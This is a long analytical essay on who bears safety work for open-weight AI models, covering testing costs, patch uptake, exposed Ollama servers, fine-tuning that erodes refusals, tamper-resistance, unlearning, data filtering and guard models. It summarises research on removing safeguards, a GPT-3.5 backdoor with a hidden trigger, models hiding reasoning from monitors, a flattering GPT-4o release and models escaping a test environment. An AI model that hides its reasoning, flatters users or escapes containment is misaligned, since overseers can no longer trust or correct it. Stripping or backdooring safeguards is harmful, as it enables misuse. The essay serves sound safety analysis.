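Much of the cost of a safety test is fixed. Somebody has to work out what could go wrong, choose the test questions, decide how to score the answers and interpret the scores. That takes roughly the same effort for a model with 50 users as for one with 5 million. Suppose a test costs £50,000. A developer that serves one model to 1,000 firms pays for one test, or £50 per firm. If each firm fine-tunes its own copy, each copy needs its own test, and the total is £50 million. A firm that planned to spend £20,000 on its whole chatbot won't spend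 £50,000 on testing it.

The firm could run a cheaper test, but getting a reliable answer from one takes some skill. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that the safety scores of fine-tuned models varied surprisingly widely after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions about a model's safety also depend on the choice of test questions and on what judges the answers. A firm that gets a good score from a single run of one test may just have been lucky.

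Many firms may not know they need a test at all. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned people who fine-tune a model are unaware that this can make it less safe, though that is their judgement, not a survey result. Developers don't always pass on their own advice, either. Chae and colleagues found that only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face came with an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has written one for Qwen, but Qwen's model cards don't mention it.

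Even a well-informed firm may have little reason to pay for testing, because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost the firm £20,000 and its customers £300,000, and a £10,000 test would catch it. On average the test prevents £32,000 of harm, but only £2,000 of that falls on the firm, so a firm that considers only its own accounts will skip the test.

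Figures on ordinary cybersecurity suggest that the firm's share can be very small. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covered 2,112 businesses, 43% of which had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Those firms' median estimate of the cost of their most disruptive one was zero, and only about one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. A survey of this size can easily miss rare and very expensive attacks, but a manager who remembers several attacks that cost nothing will be hard to persuade to spend money guarding against the next one.

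### Repairs that nobody has to install

Suppose 1,000 integrators run the same open-weight model, and its developer finds a serious flaw. The developer publishes a corrected version, and 600 integrators install it. The other 400 stay exposed. If the developer had hosted the model itself, it could have fixed the flaw for all 1,000 by replacing the model once.

The 60% is an illustration, and the real figure could well be lower. DSIT found that 34% of businesses had a policy of applying software security updates within 14 days, though firms don't always follow their policies and some update promptly without one. Ordinary software updates often take a few clicks, but replacing a model is more work. A firm that fine-tuned the old weights has to fine-tune the new ones too, then check that its product still behaves as customers expect.

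Counting firms rather than users can also exaggerate the problem. Large businesses are more likely to have an updating policy (73% do), and they have more customers. If the 600 firms that install the fix have 5,000 users each and the other 400 have 50 each, fewer than 1% of users are still exposed. That would be reassuring if the flaw made the model give bad medical advice, but much less so if it let criminals take over the computers running the model, since 400 computers are useful to a criminal however few customers their owners have.

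A risk of central repair is that a bad update also reaches everyone at once. This happened when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and later withdrew it.

A flaw in Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, shows how people can miss a fix that already exists. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, an attacker could send the program a specially made model file and read parts of the computer's memory, including users' conversations and the keys to other services. The functions involved didn't check who sent the request.

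*Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, by the security company Indusface, gives a timeline of the flaw. A researcher reported it on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February. The next day the researcher warned Ollama that releasing the fix without calling it a security update would leave operators exposed. The flaw did not get the public identifier that security teams use to track such problems until 28 April. For two months, an operator who installed urgent security updates and postponed the rest had no particular reason to install this one.

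The Ollama flaw was in the program that runs the models, not in any model's weights. But a developer that publishes corrected weights would face a similar problem, because it would also have to alert people it can't identify.

### What firms say they do

DSIT asked businesses about AI for the first time in this survey, between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The group includes firms that were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet, so the share with security practices may be somewhat higher among actual users.

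The question covered all kinds of AI, including products that a developer serves and controls, so the answers don't show that firms neglect open-weight models in particular. But neglect matters more with a downloaded model, because the firm doesn't get the filters and fixes that the developer of a served model provides.

Private surveys can give much more favourable results. CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks* reports a poll by Databarracks, a company that sells backup and disaster recovery, in which 85% of organisations said they assessed AI risk at least once a year. This may not contradict DSIT's figure, because "AI risk" could include the risk of criminals attacking the firm with AI, and a firm can assess a risk every year without acting on it. DSIT's figure is the better guide to practice because DSIT surveyed a representative sample and asked about measures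 already in place, although it too relies on firms' own reports.

People who know what precautions to take don't always take them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studies security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Nearly all the participants suggested having a model look up relevant documents before it answers, to reduce false statements, but only one reported doing so. Some recommended running models on the organisation's own machines to prevent data leaks, but relied on commercial cloud models themselves. The researchers did not set out to measure how common such gaps are, but the participants were security specialists, so lack of skill is unlikely to be the main explanation.

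### Testing after fine-tuning

The closest evidence on whether people retest a model after fine-tuning is what they write in its model card. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 derivatives of four small base models from Hugging Face. They searched the model cards for words related to fine-tuning or safety, and used a language model to classify the cards that contained them. By this classification, 1,067 cards explained the derivative's purpose, 362 identified the training data, and 147, or about 5% of the derivatives, described any safety aim or measure. For a larger base model, Llama-3.1-8B, 324 of 3,353 derivatives had cards that described one, or just under 10%.

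These numbers are a rough guide to testing, because developers may test a model without mentioning it or promise safety without testing anything. The count also seems to include some models whose "safety" aim was to remove refusals. Many public derivatives are experiments that no business would use, and a bank that fine-tunes a model for its own fraud desk has no reason to publish it. The figures are most relevant to integrators that start from somebody else's derivative. They will usually find nothing about safety on its page and will have to do the testing from scratch.

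Legal advice may not prompt the integrator to test, either. *Unlocking the Weights*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley for companies and their lawyers, lists minimum steps to take before using an open-weight model. The steps are to check the licence, find out who made the model and where, decide whether to run it in-house or pay a host, and arrange for people to review its outputs. The list doesn't mention trying to make the model misbehave, or testing it again after fine-tuning.

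A company might get that advice from its engineers instead. Cooley's briefing warns that a company running its own model becomes responsible for access controls, usage monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content. The company may also have no provider that has agreed to cover its losses if the outputs cause harm. But the briefing gives lawyers little help in judging whether the company has done this work well.

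### Models left open to the internet

Internet scans give more direct evidence of behaviour than surveys and model cards, which record what people say. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to anyone online. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, looked for computers on which somebody had changed that setting and found 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days. China had the largest share, at a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

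That total overstates how many were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the computers only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. In a separate count, *Ollama Drama*, Censys was confident of only 10,600 exposed copies of Ollama. So people probably leave tens of thousands of models open to strangers for long periods.

About 48% of the computers advertised "tool-calling", which lets a model run code or operate other software. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk it found, since a stranger could ask such a model for a company's internal files. But advertising tool-calling shows only that a model supports it, not that anyone has connected the model to sensitive files. At least 201 computers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard prompt telling the model to ignore its guardrails, though the scan could detect only some of these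 prompts.

The scans show that many people fail to take a very basic precaution, even though leaving Ollama's default setting alone takes no effort. High testing costs can't explain this failure. Ignorance probably explains some of it, and so may the fact that a good part of the harm falls on others. If a criminal uses an exposed model to write spam, the owner pays for the electricity, but the spam goes to other people. The scans can't show what proportion of integrators are careless, because they miss properly secured models and can't reliably distinguish a clinic's server from a student's laptop.

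### Cheaper tools and outside help

Integrators might not need much skill or money if they could share tools. Han and Takahashi built a tool to be shared in this way. They compare how a base model responds to harmful and harmless prompts, and use the difference to make a small file that strengthens the model's refusals. Anyone who has fine-tuned that base model can attach the file without further training, and remove it if it causes problems. One file could therefore serve hundreds of derivatives.

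The results are promising but uneven. On small Llama derivatives, the patch recovered about 55% of the performance lost in fine-tuning, averaged over four measures: refusing harmful requests, refusing help with hacking, accepting harmless requests, and general ability. On refusing harmful requests alone, the patched models did better than the original. On Qwen derivatives, the average recovery was about 36%, and gains in safety reduced the other abilities more. An integrator would therefore have to know that the patch exists and still test the patched model.

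Firms can also buy help. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security services in the UK. They said 35% of their services cost clients nothing and 37% cost £50,000 a year or more. DSIT concludes that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That seems a little optimistic when more than a third of the services cost as much as an employee. The prices also don't show what a small firm would pay to have one fine-tuned model tested properly.

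When these companies explained why some clients showed little interest, they mostly said that clients gave security a low priority or underestimated the danger. The companies are not neutral about whether their own prices put customers off, but their explanation fits the Ollama scans and suggests that cheaper tools alone won't achieve much. The market is also least developed for securing AI after deployment, where integrators most need help. Few providers offered the same post-deployment services, and 16% offered no help with regular security updates.

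Many small and medium-sized firms already rely on outside providers for ordinary computer security. DSIT found that 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium-sized ones had one. A construction firm told interviewers that its provider looks for vulnerabilities and fixes them. Such a provider could also update the models of hundreds of clients at once. This suggests that the skills problem can be solved, though it doesn't show that anyone has solved it yet.

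### Pressure from insurers and buyers

Insurers and large customers could give integrators the incentive they lack, and in ordinary cybersecurity they have begun to. In DSIT's survey, the share of large businesses that required their suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year. Only 155 large businesses took part, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Among businesses of all sizes, the share was 11%. One charity said that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the UK government.

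But buyers don't always insist. A medium-sized firm told interviewers that it had adopted a new customer database even after pointing out that the product didn't support multi-factor authentication.

Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure settings, access controls, protection against malware, and software updates. A firm that followed it would probably close an exposed Ollama server and install the fix for Ollama's memory leak. But the certificate does not cover how a model behaves, so a hospital could be certified even if its model ranked messages about chest pain last. Some AI security companies told DSIT that demand would grow if insurers began to require AI security services, which suggests that few insurers require them yet.

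### A few hosts acting for many

The most promising reply to the sceptics is that many integrators never handle the weights themselves. They pay a host to run an open-weight model, and the host can add filters or install a fix for all its customers. Cooley notes that such hosts may also offer contractual protections and established security controls. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 integrators in the earlier example use hosts that install the fix promptly. If 60% of the remaining 300 install it themselves, 120 stay exposed instead of 400.

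Nobody knows how close this is to the real proportion because, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, no central source of data covers all the places where people run open models.

SentinelLABS traced 32% of the exposed copies of Ollama to the largest cloud companies, which can shut down a machine that somebody is abusing. But these companies were mostly renting computers to customers who had chosen and installed the models themselves, and a cloud company in that position doesn't normally update its customers' software. Another 32% were on home and telecoms networks, where often only the owner can intervene.

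Hosts can do less for integrators that have fine-tuned a model. A host can replace the standard version of Qwen for everyone who uses it, but a hospital that has trained its own version on local patients' messages has to repeat that training on the repaired model and test the result. A host could offer this as a service, but it would have to retrain and test each customer's model separately, which would lose much of the saving from making one repair for everyone.

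## Whether safeguards built in by training survive modification

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. A host therefore can't assume that a model is still safe after a hospital has trained it on local patients' messages.

"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" reports tests of Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Each model received 330 requests for things that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as help with malware or fraud, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning raised the share of replies with the worst score from 0.3%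 to 16.1% for Llama (from 1 reply to 53) and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The problem therefore also affects closed models that customers can fine-tune, although a company that sells fine-tuning through an API can test the result before anyone uses it.

### Why refusals are shallow

Safety training uses far less data than pre-training. It mostly teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and it leaves in place what the model has already learned about virology or programming.

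*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for why safety training is easy to disturb. It may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the model's parameters. Further training may also pull the model back towards its pre-training, where it saw most of its data, an effect called "elasticity".

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked inside models to find out why fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. They took models that gave almost no unsafe answers and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the share of unsafe answers rose to 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

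They then measured how sensitive the model's responses were to small changes in different parts of the network. Their measure is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the right response changes as the weights move in the most sensitive direction. Fine-tuning made one component of the final layer 11.2 times as sensitive for refusals, but only about 1.2 times as sensitive for science questions. The internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. On this account, fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of harmful requests intact but disrupts its connection to the answer. This would also explain why Guo and colleagues could restore refusals with a few safety examples.

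Removing training examples that conflict with the model's safety training is not a reliable protection. Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least, and a random selection, and all three did similar damage. The 85.7% loss is a maximum, though, and the model they examined most closely had been safety-trained only on a research dataset, so a commercial model might lose less.

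### What an honest integrator ships

Several medical models are less safe than the general models they came from, but the size of the loss varies widely. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B called UltraMedical scored 61.2 for unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions, compared with 1.6 for the original. Another medical version of the same model scored only 4.8. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, found that medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of the larger Qwen3-32B by more, from 6.40 to 4.85.

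The results also depend on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models as controllers for a care robot. Models in the UltraMedical family were consistently safer than the models they were built from, while Meditron3 and two other medical families were less safe. The two studies may have used different versions of UltraMedical. Even so, a company that chose UltraMedical because of the robot test could find that it answers patients' questions unsafely.

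For the hospital that sorts patients' messages, worse judgement would matter much more than lost refusals, because its system can only judge which of two messages is more urgent. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) used pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. A medical version of Qwen3-8B gave biased judgements on 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 for the original. With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference, but the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

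If the hospital later used the same weights in a chatbot for patients, it would also need the refusals, and it might not know that fine-tuning had removed them. The fine-tuned model is better at its job and nearly as good at everything else, so ordinary product tests would not reveal the loss. The developer's published refusal rate applies only to the original weights, so even an honest integrator can ship a model whose refusals have not been tested.

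The simplest way to check whether safeguards survive fine-tuning is to give the model the same harmful requests before and after. The requests should cover many subjects, because Qi and colleagues found that refusals weakened more in some subjects, including malware and fraud, than in others. They also found that training in larger steps generally weakened refusals more, so the integrator's engineers can partly control how much the safeguards weaken.

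Repairs to safeguards also need testing. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the Alpaca data, its rate of the most harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 500 safety examples mixed into the data, the rate was 19.7%, and using 1,000 examples did no better. Guo and colleagues had more success in restoring refusals, so the result probably depends on the model and the method.

An integrator that starts from a model a stranger has modified has a harder problem, because someone may have deliberately tampered with the model. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 designed to behave badly only when a request contained a hidden trigger. It gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, which looks acceptable, but to 63.3% of requests with the trigger. An integrator that didn't know the trigger would be unlikely to find this behavior with a standard test.

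### Refusals against someone who wants them gone

Someone who intends to misuse a model has no reason to repair its refusals, and can keep modifying a private copy until it stops refusing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models withstand nine kinds of modification, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks. They tried 40 configurations of each kind on each model and recorded the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. This limit is sensible because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason isn't much use to a criminal.

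Every model, including the five with extra training to resist tampering, had a worst result above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how compliant, specific and convincing the replies are, so it doesn't show that a small model could give competent help with a serious attack.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) looked at how the danger changes with a model's size. It defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It estimates dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests that the model complies with by its accuracy on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves.

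In Meta's Llama 3 family, intact models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and models with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. A model's score can be calculated by multiplying its compliance rate by its accuracy. If modification raised compliance from 3% to 90% at both sizes, the small model's score would rise from about 0.02 to 0.50 and the large model's from about 0.03 to 0.77. Someone who tested only the intact versions would think the two models were almost equally safe.

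Dombrowski and colleagues found the same widening gap in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, but they tested only these two families. The multiplication is also crude, because a model can get a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing, and one that answers harmless questions well may be worse at dangerous ones. Still, a gap that widens with model size is what one would expect if safety training suppresses knowledge without removing it, since larger models have more knowledge to suppress.

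### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove unwanted knowledge from a finished model. With a reliable method, Z.ai could have deleted GLM-5.3's hacking skill during the two-week delay. A common approach trains the model so that its internal activity on the unwanted subject turns into noise, while its activity on other subjects stays the same.

So far, unlearning tends not to last. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a model that scores low right after unlearning may still have the knowledge but be suppressing it.

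*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) reports tests from the AI company Reflection. The researchers wanted a method that would remove one ability, keep it from returning when someone attacked the model, and leave related abilities intact. To avoid handling dangerous material, they used harmless stand-ins, such as knowledge of capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl, in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

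The Perl experiments aimed to stop Qwen3-8B from writing working Perl without harming its ability in two other programming languages, Python and Bash. Editing all 36 layers made the share of working Perl attempts fall slowly at first, then drop from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. This left almost no chance to stop at the right moment, and in several runs the model's Bash deteriorated before its Perl had fallen far enough. Editing a single layer kept side effects within the set limits in all five runs, but each model regained at least half of its lost Perl skill after training on eight examples.

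Facts were also hard to remove completely. After the deepest edits, two Qwen models ranked the right completion of a geography question first only 47% to 60% of the time. But when the researchers asked the models to judge each candidate answer with a yes or no, the true answer ranked first for every fact. Even these incomplete deletions damaged other abilities more than the limit the researchers had set.

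Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They tested small models and harmless topics, so another method might do better on virology in a larger model, but a developer would need evidence of that before relying on such a method.

### Tamper-resistant training and its tests

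In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the model's weights until the attacks stop working. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and described it as the first to withstand rigorous testing. Its developers reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update of the weights) in tests with 28 simulated attackers. The developers of another defence, RepNoise, reported that a model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

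Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests on the developers' published models. For RepNoise, they began with the original code, data and settings and changed only the order of the training examples, using a different shuffle in each of five runs where the original test had always used the same order. Different shuffles were enough to make both RepNoise and TAR fail. Small changes to the training settings or to the format of the test questions could also reverse the result.

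A real attacker can try many shuffles and keep the best one, so a defence that works on average may offer no protection. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review by Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred steps.

Developers can mislead themselves in other ways:

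- They may test only the start and end of an attack. *TamperTest* instead follows a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning, which shows how quickly the protection fails.
- They may test only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may get what they want more cheaply through its prompts or internal activity, without changing the weights.
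- They may test the wrong copy. Developers often train a model at high numerical precision and publish it at a lower one, and the rounding can erase small changes. In some of Proud and Fram's Perl runs, the apparent forgetting was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the copy they had been training.

Qi and colleagues compare a sensible claim about a safeguard to the rating on a safe. The manufacturer of a TL-15 safe promises only that it will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise say which attacks a model had withstood and for how long. The comparison slightly overstates the protection a model's safeguard gives, because the police may reach a safe within 15 minutes, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has a private copy of a model. The safeguard's value then depends on whether the attack costs more than the attacker is able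 or willing to spend.

A safeguard that is weak against attackers could still be worth having if it survived ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker can reshuffle the fine-tuning data to find the one order in five that breaks a model's refusals, but a hospital adapting the model for its own use has no reason to do this. Qi and colleagues treat accidental loss of safeguards as a separate question from deliberate attack, and a developer would need separate tests for it.

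### Leaving the material out

Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with the same design but different training data, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted to exclude biology that might help someone make a biological weapon, and used the biology part of WMDP to measure how much of it a model had learned.

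Both filters used a list of keywords taken from 24,453 scientific documents. The stricter one removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The milder one used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the final phase and restore the harmless ones, so it removed only about 5% there. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same amount.

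The filtered models did much worse on the hazardous biology. When they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They showed no overall decline on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pre-training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. An integrator who adapts a filtered model to ordinary work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing biology knowledge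 by accident.

Resisting 10,000 steps is less impressive than it sounds because each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the likely cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think an attacker would struggle more to find good training material, and note that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need.

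### When the missing information is in the prompt

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, choosing ones that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models had never learned the facts, but they could still understand the abstracts and answered well when given them in the prompt.

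Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But no model, even with both defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool may add little danger, because a person could do the same search. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long technical paper, which the person may need the model's help to understand.

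Teaching the models false biology was meant to hinder later attacks, but it worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

Their models were far weaker than the best open-weight models of the time and had not been trained as chatbots. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard version of the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on that version, so they used harder versions for their results. A much more capable model might work out missing facts from related material. Casper and colleagues list this problem among their 16 open technical problems, along with filtering images and text in many languages.

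### Where filtering works

Other evidence suggests that filtering could become more effective in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested the removal of medical knowledge by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the filtered data would have needed 7,000 times as much computing to match a model trained on all the data at predicting medical text. The effect was weaker in smaller models. The filter was thorough enough that a hospital would have no use for the resulting model, but the figure doesn't show how quickly an attacker could restore the knowledge by training the model on medical text.

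OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, where reducing the hazardous biology in the training data had no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to say why. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It has not done so for narrower scientific topics, or for simple tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests.

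O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason for this difference. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. Abusive language needs no special knowledge, and a model that has seen less of it may be worse at recognising and avoiding it. To shape a model's tendencies, adding training data may work better than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents to the training data to encourage better behaviour, and found that this complemented later safety training with little loss of general ability.

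Developers also have commercial reasons to keep as much data as they can. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that when computing is plentiful and data are scarce, "the best data filter is no data filter". The experiments tested filters for low-quality text, not hazardous text, but a developer short of data will be reluctant to discard 8% of it for either reason.

### What this means for developers and deployers

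The case for doing safety work before release is strongest for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as engineering a virus. Filtering the pre-training data is the only method discussed here that has withstood thousands of steps of attack, and an integrator can't do it later. The developer therefore has to decide what data to leave out before it knows how capable the model will be.

The developer can train refusals into a model once for everybody, but whoever fine-tunes the model has to check that the refusals still work. People who want deployers to do the safety work are right about this check, provided the deployer is honest. Among hostile deployers, refusals mainly stop those who lack the skill to modify a model and haven't found a copy that somebody else has modified.

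Training methods can't prevent many harms. A developer can't filter out the ability to write a convincing email, and the knowledge needed to attack software is closely tied to the knowledge needed to repair it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. None of these methods would stop the hospital's model from misjudging a message about chest pain.

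Search tools weaken even data filtering, the safeguard with the best result. If a company builds a research assistant on a model trained on filtered data and connects it to a library of virology papers, the assistant can read what the developer left out of training. The company then has to decide which papers the assistant may open for which users.

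## How well added safeguards work when the deployer wants them

The company with the virology library could have a guard model read each question to its research assistant and block the ones that look dangerous, or it could let the assistant open only the papers that the person asking is cleared to read. The guard model will sometimes misjudge a question, but the access rule works however someone words the question, provided the company has set it up correctly.

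Many other deployment-time safeguards also work by judging content or restricting what the system can do. We can see what they can achieve by first assuming that the deployer is honest and willing to pay for them.

### How the safeguards work

A guard model on the input classifies each request as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it, often adding a category such as fraud or violence. The surrounding software then passes the request on or refuses it. A guard on the output checks the answer before the user sees it, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent question. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says deployers can also monitor a model's internal activity and written reasoning. It warns developers against using what they find in the reasoning as training feedback, because the model may learn to hide suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted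 answer.

Many guards give a score, and the deployer sets the threshold at which the software blocks something. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard simplifies this choice. Its strict mode treats controversial cases as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

With permissions, the software that carries out a model's requests checks each one against a list of allowed actions. For example, if a hospital's list doesn't include changing prescriptions, a request to change one fails, whether the model made a mistake or followed an instruction hidden in a patient's message.

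Isolation means running the model, or the code it writes, in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no route to the rest of the network. A coding agent that deletes everything it can reach will then delete only the contents of the sandbox.

These restrictions hold whatever the model is trying to do, but only if people have built them correctly. A software flaw let OpenAI's models out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. Restrictions also don't prevent harm from actions the deployer allows, such as ranking a message about chest pain last.

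Requiring human approval restricts the software, which can't act until someone agrees, but it also relies on that person's judgement, which can be wrong. Some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts, according to the update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Human approval suits actions that are rare and important. A clinician can think carefully about five prescription changes a day, but an engineer asked to approve 500 file edits will probably start approving them without reading them.

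Logs and shutdown limit harm after something has started to go wrong. A log lets the hospital find every message the system ranked wrongly last week, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself. Shutdown prevents further harm but can't recall an email an agent has already sent. Both depend on somebody reading the logs and having the authority to stop the system.

Researchers have also proposed systems in which users set explicit permissions for their agents and keep logs that others can audit. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* says it is too early to tell whether these systems will be effective or practical at scale. There is much more evidence about guard models, which researchers can test on labelled examples.

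### What independent tests found

Three downloadable guards appear in many of the recent tests. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard apply fixed lists of harm categories, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that the deployer writes.

Most tests report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

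F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect guard has an F1 score of 100%. But F1 doesn't directly count the harmless items a guard correctly lets through, so a useless guard that flags everything still scores 67% on a test where half the items are harmful.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts came from a public collection covering nine kinds of risk, and the harmless ones came from real conversations. The paper also tested how well the guards judged models' reasoning and final answers, using 5,000 of the responses that four models gave to the prompts.

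In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) based their definition of harm on 17 regulatory sources, including AI laws, draft laws and guidelines. They wrote test items in 13 language settings without translation. Some items were plain requests, some put the same intent in a fuller local context, and others were model answers close to the line between allowed and forbidden.

| Test | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Qwen3Guard-8B | Llama Guard 4 |
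|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, prompts (F1) | 87.0 | 88.4 | 66.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, final answers (F1) | 81.4 | 83.6 | 62.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, reasoning (F1) | 79.6 | 75.7 | 50.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, plain requests (detected / false alarms) | 94% / 27% | 44% / 6% | 30% / 4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, requests in context (detected / false alarms) | 72% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 16% / 1% |
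| Zhao and colleagues, answers (detected / false alarms) | 44% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 13% |

Qwen3Guard does well on the first test, by Alibaba's own figures. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts. This slightly overstates what a deployer would get, because it uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, and a deployer has to pick a mode before knowing what people will ask. Llama Guard 4 did much worse, scoring below the 73 or so it would have got by flagging every prompt, since about 57% of the prompts were harmful. It mainly erred by letting harmful content through.

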